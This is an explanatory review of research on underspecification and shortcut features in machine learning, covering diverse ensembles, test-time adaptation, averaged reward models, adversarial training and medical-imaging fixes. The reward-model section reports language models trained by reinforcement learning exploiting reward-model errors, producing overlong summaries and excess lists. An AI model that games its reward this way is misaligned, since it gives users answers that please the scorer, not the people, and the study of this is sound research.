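Models trained in the ordinary way used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit, although the same architecture could learn all four pictures almost as well as the data allowed. This is the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found, and again the objective did not require models to ignore the other features. In the rows with only the independence constraint, models tended to rely on one pixel or a handful, and Teney and colleagues compare such solutions to adversarial examples. Much of the near-optimal set seems to consist of functions that nobody would want, so a search for variety needs some guidance about what real images look like.

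On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, Teney and colleagues froze an existing network and trained only new linear classifiers on its features. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at a new hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of 12 classifiers trained with both constraints reached 81.6%. The frozen network therefore already extracted features that worked better at the new hospital, but the classifiers from ordinary training did not use them.

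The 81.6% figure applies only if someone can pick the best classifier, and the constraints also produced classifiers worse than the ordinary one. Accuracy on familiar hospitals did not correlate with accuracy on either of two sets of slides from other hospitals, and the classifier that did best on one set was usually not the best on the other. Teney and colleagues conclude that one cannot use in-distribution accuracy to choose among the candidates without further assumptions.

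A few labelled examples from the new source can be enough to choose between trained models. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy at that hospital as a whole. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a related method that trains models to agree on the training data and differ on unlabelled new data. With four labels from the new source, it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that had 128. Four labels can be enough because they are used only to choose between models that are already trained. If two models disagree on half of the new images, four images picked at random have a 15 in 16 chance of including at least one on which they disagree.

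Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that methods that train a second model to differ from the first depend heavily on the unlabelled data. They reused Shah and colleagues' training pictures, which pair zeros with cars and ones with trucks. If the first model learns the digit, D-BAT pushes the second to disagree with it on every unlabelled picture. The second model then learns to use the vehicle if the unlabelled pictures reverse all the pairs, showing zeros with trucks and ones with cars. If the pairs are random, a model that uses the vehicle agrees with the first model half the time, so D-BAT pushes the second model away from using the vehicle. The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* trains models to give statistically independent answers, so it works best with random pairs.

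Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when a method was used on a mixture other than the one that suited it best, even though Benoit and colleagues assumed that the best candidate model would always be chosen. On standard tests, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two models did not meaningfully improve results. Training diverse models can thus uncover a neglected feature, but only if the developer already knows something about how features will combine in the new data.

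### Adapting several copies to new data

Some methods go on adjusting a model after training, using the unlabelled images that it meets in use. Since no labels are available, they usually make the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each class. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, whether or not it is right.

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted one network five times to images with severe zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, at 34.6%, so the entropy objective could not be used to tell which runs were more accurate.

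One method, published in July 2026, adapts several copies of a model at once, makes them differ from one another, and averages their predictions. The copies differ only in their normalisation parameters, which rescale the activity inside the network. The method was tested on images that arrived one at a time, with 15 kinds of image damage. A vision transformer's average accuracy was 60.6% with one copy, 62.2% with several, and 63.4% when the method also pushed the copies' predictions to differ. A ResNet-50 improved from 44.4% to 46.9% when the method pushed the copies' input gradients to differ.

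Accuracy improved most where single runs had varied most. The transformer's accuracy on zoom blur rose from 38.4% to 54.8%, and ResNet-50's accuracy on fog rose from 35.1% to 58.9%. This pattern would be expected if the method works by reducing the effect of an arbitrary choice. However, ResNet-50's runs also varied a lot on zoom blur, and there its accuracy fell slightly, from 26.1% to 25.6%.

### Averaging reward models

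Averaging has had its most detailed test on reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given question doesn't change these chances, so preference data doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to set that level with an extra penalty before they could combine scores from different models.

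In one study, researchers pretrained a language model with five random seeds at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per size and task. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out preferences about summaries and helpful answers had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models agreed much less when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. When there were 16 answers to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Each reward model also gave its own choices higher scores than the others did. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared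 part of this overestimate, while those from other runs gave noticeably lower scores.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes a reward model's errors matter more, because that answer is often one the reward model overrates. This effect is stronger when developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high scores. Its answers then become less like those that people compared, so the preferences constrain the scores less. The reward models agreed less with each other as this training went on.

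Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models at a time. They used a larger reward model as the judge and counted how often it scored the selected summary above one from the original language model. It did so for 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs. The judge was trained on the same preference data and might have shared some errors, but averaging also gave better results when judged by a separate language model that was not trained on that data.

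Averaging did not remove the errors that all the reward models had in common:

- After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers that people had judged.
- After training for good summaries, the summaries were twice as long.
- After training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

These shared errors may not all have the same cause. Lists were about equally common in the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected, so the preferences gave no obvious reason to reward them. A shared inductive bias is a plausible explanation for that error. But people slightly preferred longer summaries, so the objective gave some reward for length, and reinforcement learning increased length much more than people had asked for.

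*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of when averaging helps. It studies an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The answer's score is r, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, this multiplier is too large by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 for λ = 1 and 148 for λ = 0.2. Small errors in the score can therefore have large effects when the penalty is weak.

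Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on the average of n independently trained reward models approaches, as n grows, the result of training on the average of all possible reward models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors cancel on average, the result approaches what training on people's true preferences would produce, but any bias the models share remains.

In an invented example, a language model writes 16 answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each reward model's score includes an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The answer with the highest average score across the reward models therefore has an expected true quality of 1.77/√(1 + v), where v is the variance of the error that remains after averaging.

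| Reward models averaged | All errors independent | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.44 |

When reward models share errors, averaging five of them achieves most of the possible improvement, and adding more hardly helps. Averaging removes the differences that under-specification produces between runs, but it has no effect on a preference that every run acquires, whether from the objective or from an inductive bias.

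### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst small change to each image, acts on features that ordinary copies of a network share. It is hard to tell from most papers how much accuracy this loses, because they report the accuracy of the robust network but not that of an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained models, with ordinary networks. The last column of the table gives the average loss of accuracy relative to an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, for the robust networks that had such a counterpart. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

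| Test images and largest change | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss against same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The first row is close to the loss of 4.5 points that Ilyas and colleagues measured for the same size of attack. Under the 8/255 limit, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the ranking correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary network correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered images. One robust ImageNet network was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. But for many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracy from an older training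 recipe, which may make the robust networks look better.

The losses fit the idea that non-robust features carry information that robust ones lack. The CIFAR-10 entry that came closest to the best ordinary network under the 8/255 limit also fits this idea, since it combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. But some of the loss probably occurs because robust features are hard to learn from limited examples. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) notes that additional unlabelled images improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which would not happen if robust features simply lacked the necessary information. It still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

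### Changing the training images

Developers can also change the images so that an unwanted feature becomes harder to use. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, distorted chest X-rays by rotating them up to 90 degrees, slanting them, shrinking them and applying a fisheye effect. Networks trained and tested on the distorted images recognised race with an average AUC of about 0.78, down from about 0.95 on ordinary ones. The AUC for recognising sex barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.986.

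Wang and colleagues then trained networks to detect ten radiological findings. Training on distorted images lowered the average AUC from 0.744 to 0.724. The gap in error rates fell from 0.055 to 0.052 between racial groups and from 0.027 to 0.021 between the sexes. Both reductions are small compared with their margins of error, and some other gaps grew, including the AUC gap between age groups.

Wang and colleagues argue that the gaps shrank because the networks could no longer use demographic shortcuts. The results for sex fit this explanation poorly. The gap in error rates between the sexes shrank by 22%, compared with 5% for race, although the distortions hardly affected how well the networks recognized sex. The experiment shows that distortion can prevent a network from recognizing race, but it gives only weak evidence that this makes diagnoses fairer.

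Editing one finding at a time gives a more specific test. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that adds a disease described in words to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. When the researchers added single findings to X-rays of patients with no recorded abnormality, every existing diagnostic model they tested also changed its predictions for findings they had not added. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the model Ark+'s scores for all the findings tested by 20 to 58 percentile points.

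Some of these responses may have been correct, because the edits were not perfectly specific. When Cooke and colleagues asked for fluid in the lungs (oedema), the heart also looked enlarged in 92% of the images. For other findings, this happened in 35–50% of cases.

They then trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. On held-out images, it had a higher AUC for all six findings than an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same collection, by 0.04 to 0.14. The largest gain was for oedema, from 0.766 to 0.901. On PadChest, a collection not used in training, the new model's AUC was 0.01 to 0.11 higher for five findings and slightly lower for lung masses. The image generator inside RoentMod was trained on another large collection, so the edited images may have helped partly by adding information from more patients.

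The edited images also introduced a new shortcut, the opposite of the misleading correlation they replaced. Each edit added only one finding, so the new model learned to give lower scores to other findings whenever one was present, even though real patients often have several conditions at once. Cooke and colleagues call this negative shortcut learning.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, a July 2026 paper from the company Waiv, fine-tunes pretrained models for tissue slides so that scanners and stains have less effect on their embeddings. Across ten models, the average robustness index, which compares biological similarity with hospital similarity, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. For one of them, Phikon-v2, it rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, the clusters in Phikon-v2's embeddings partly matched the medical centre and had no relation to whether the tissue contained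 a tumour. Afterwards, they matched tumour status and not the centre, although none of the five centres had supplied images for fine-tuning.

The models' average score on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. On a set of single-tile tests, eight models improved, one stayed the same and one became slightly worse. This is quite different from the result of adversarial training, and it suggests that much of the hospital signal the models had encoded was unnecessary for these tasks. The index describes embeddings, however, so these results do not establish how much more reliable a diagnosis would be at a new hospital.

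### When an unfamiliar feature is good evidence

One objection to all these remedies is that a feature can be valid evidence even if people do not use it. A model that ignored a faint early sign of disease, for example, would miss cases. Removing strange-looking features would also make models worse at the tasks where they might add most to human expertise.

The evidence supports part of this objection. Adversarially trained networks lose accuracy, and the non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs predicted the true classes of ordinary images. In the X-rays Wang and colleagues used, almost all findings were statistically associated with race, age and sex. Some of these associations, such as the one between age and an enlarged heart, reflect real differences in how common a condition is, so a model that discards everything related to age may also lose useful information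 about the heart.

Whether to keep a predictive but fragile feature depends partly on how often it will fail. Take the CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies of 99.5% and 93.6% on unaltered images, and suppose that the ordinary one gets every attacked image wrong, while the robust one still gets 75.3% right. If a share p of images are attacked, the two are equally accurate when

99.5 × (1 − p) = 93.6 × (1 − p) + 75.3 × p

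which gives p of about 7%. If attacks are rarer than this, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which would be a poor assumption for a security system or a cancer test.

People's habits are not a reliable guide to which features are legitimate. Teney and colleagues point out that prioritising colour or texture over shape would be a mistake for naming birds but makes sense for traffic signs and some medical images. Training on rotated pictures may help a model identify flowers but not traffic signs. Developers have to decide which features are appropriate from their knowledge of the task, because a dataset in which two features work equally well does not show which one to use.

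Researchers can test whether a feature reflects the patient or the scanner by scanning the same tissue on several machines. The *Robustifying* paper uses a collection called SCORPION, in which 480 tissue samples each went through five scanners. Differences between scans of one sample carry no information about the disease, so a model can ignore them without losing any. In the paper's test, a model had to match each tile to the same piece of tissue from another scanner, with very similar neighbouring tiles as decoys. Fine-tuning raised H-Optimus-0's score from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, so the model had become less sensitive to the scanner without losing fine detail in the tissue.

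Researchers cannot collect pairs of scans that differ only in the patient's race or age, because they cannot scan the same patient as a member of two racial groups or at two ages on the same day. Deciding whether a model should use a feature related to race or age requires medical knowledge of why that feature predicts the disease.
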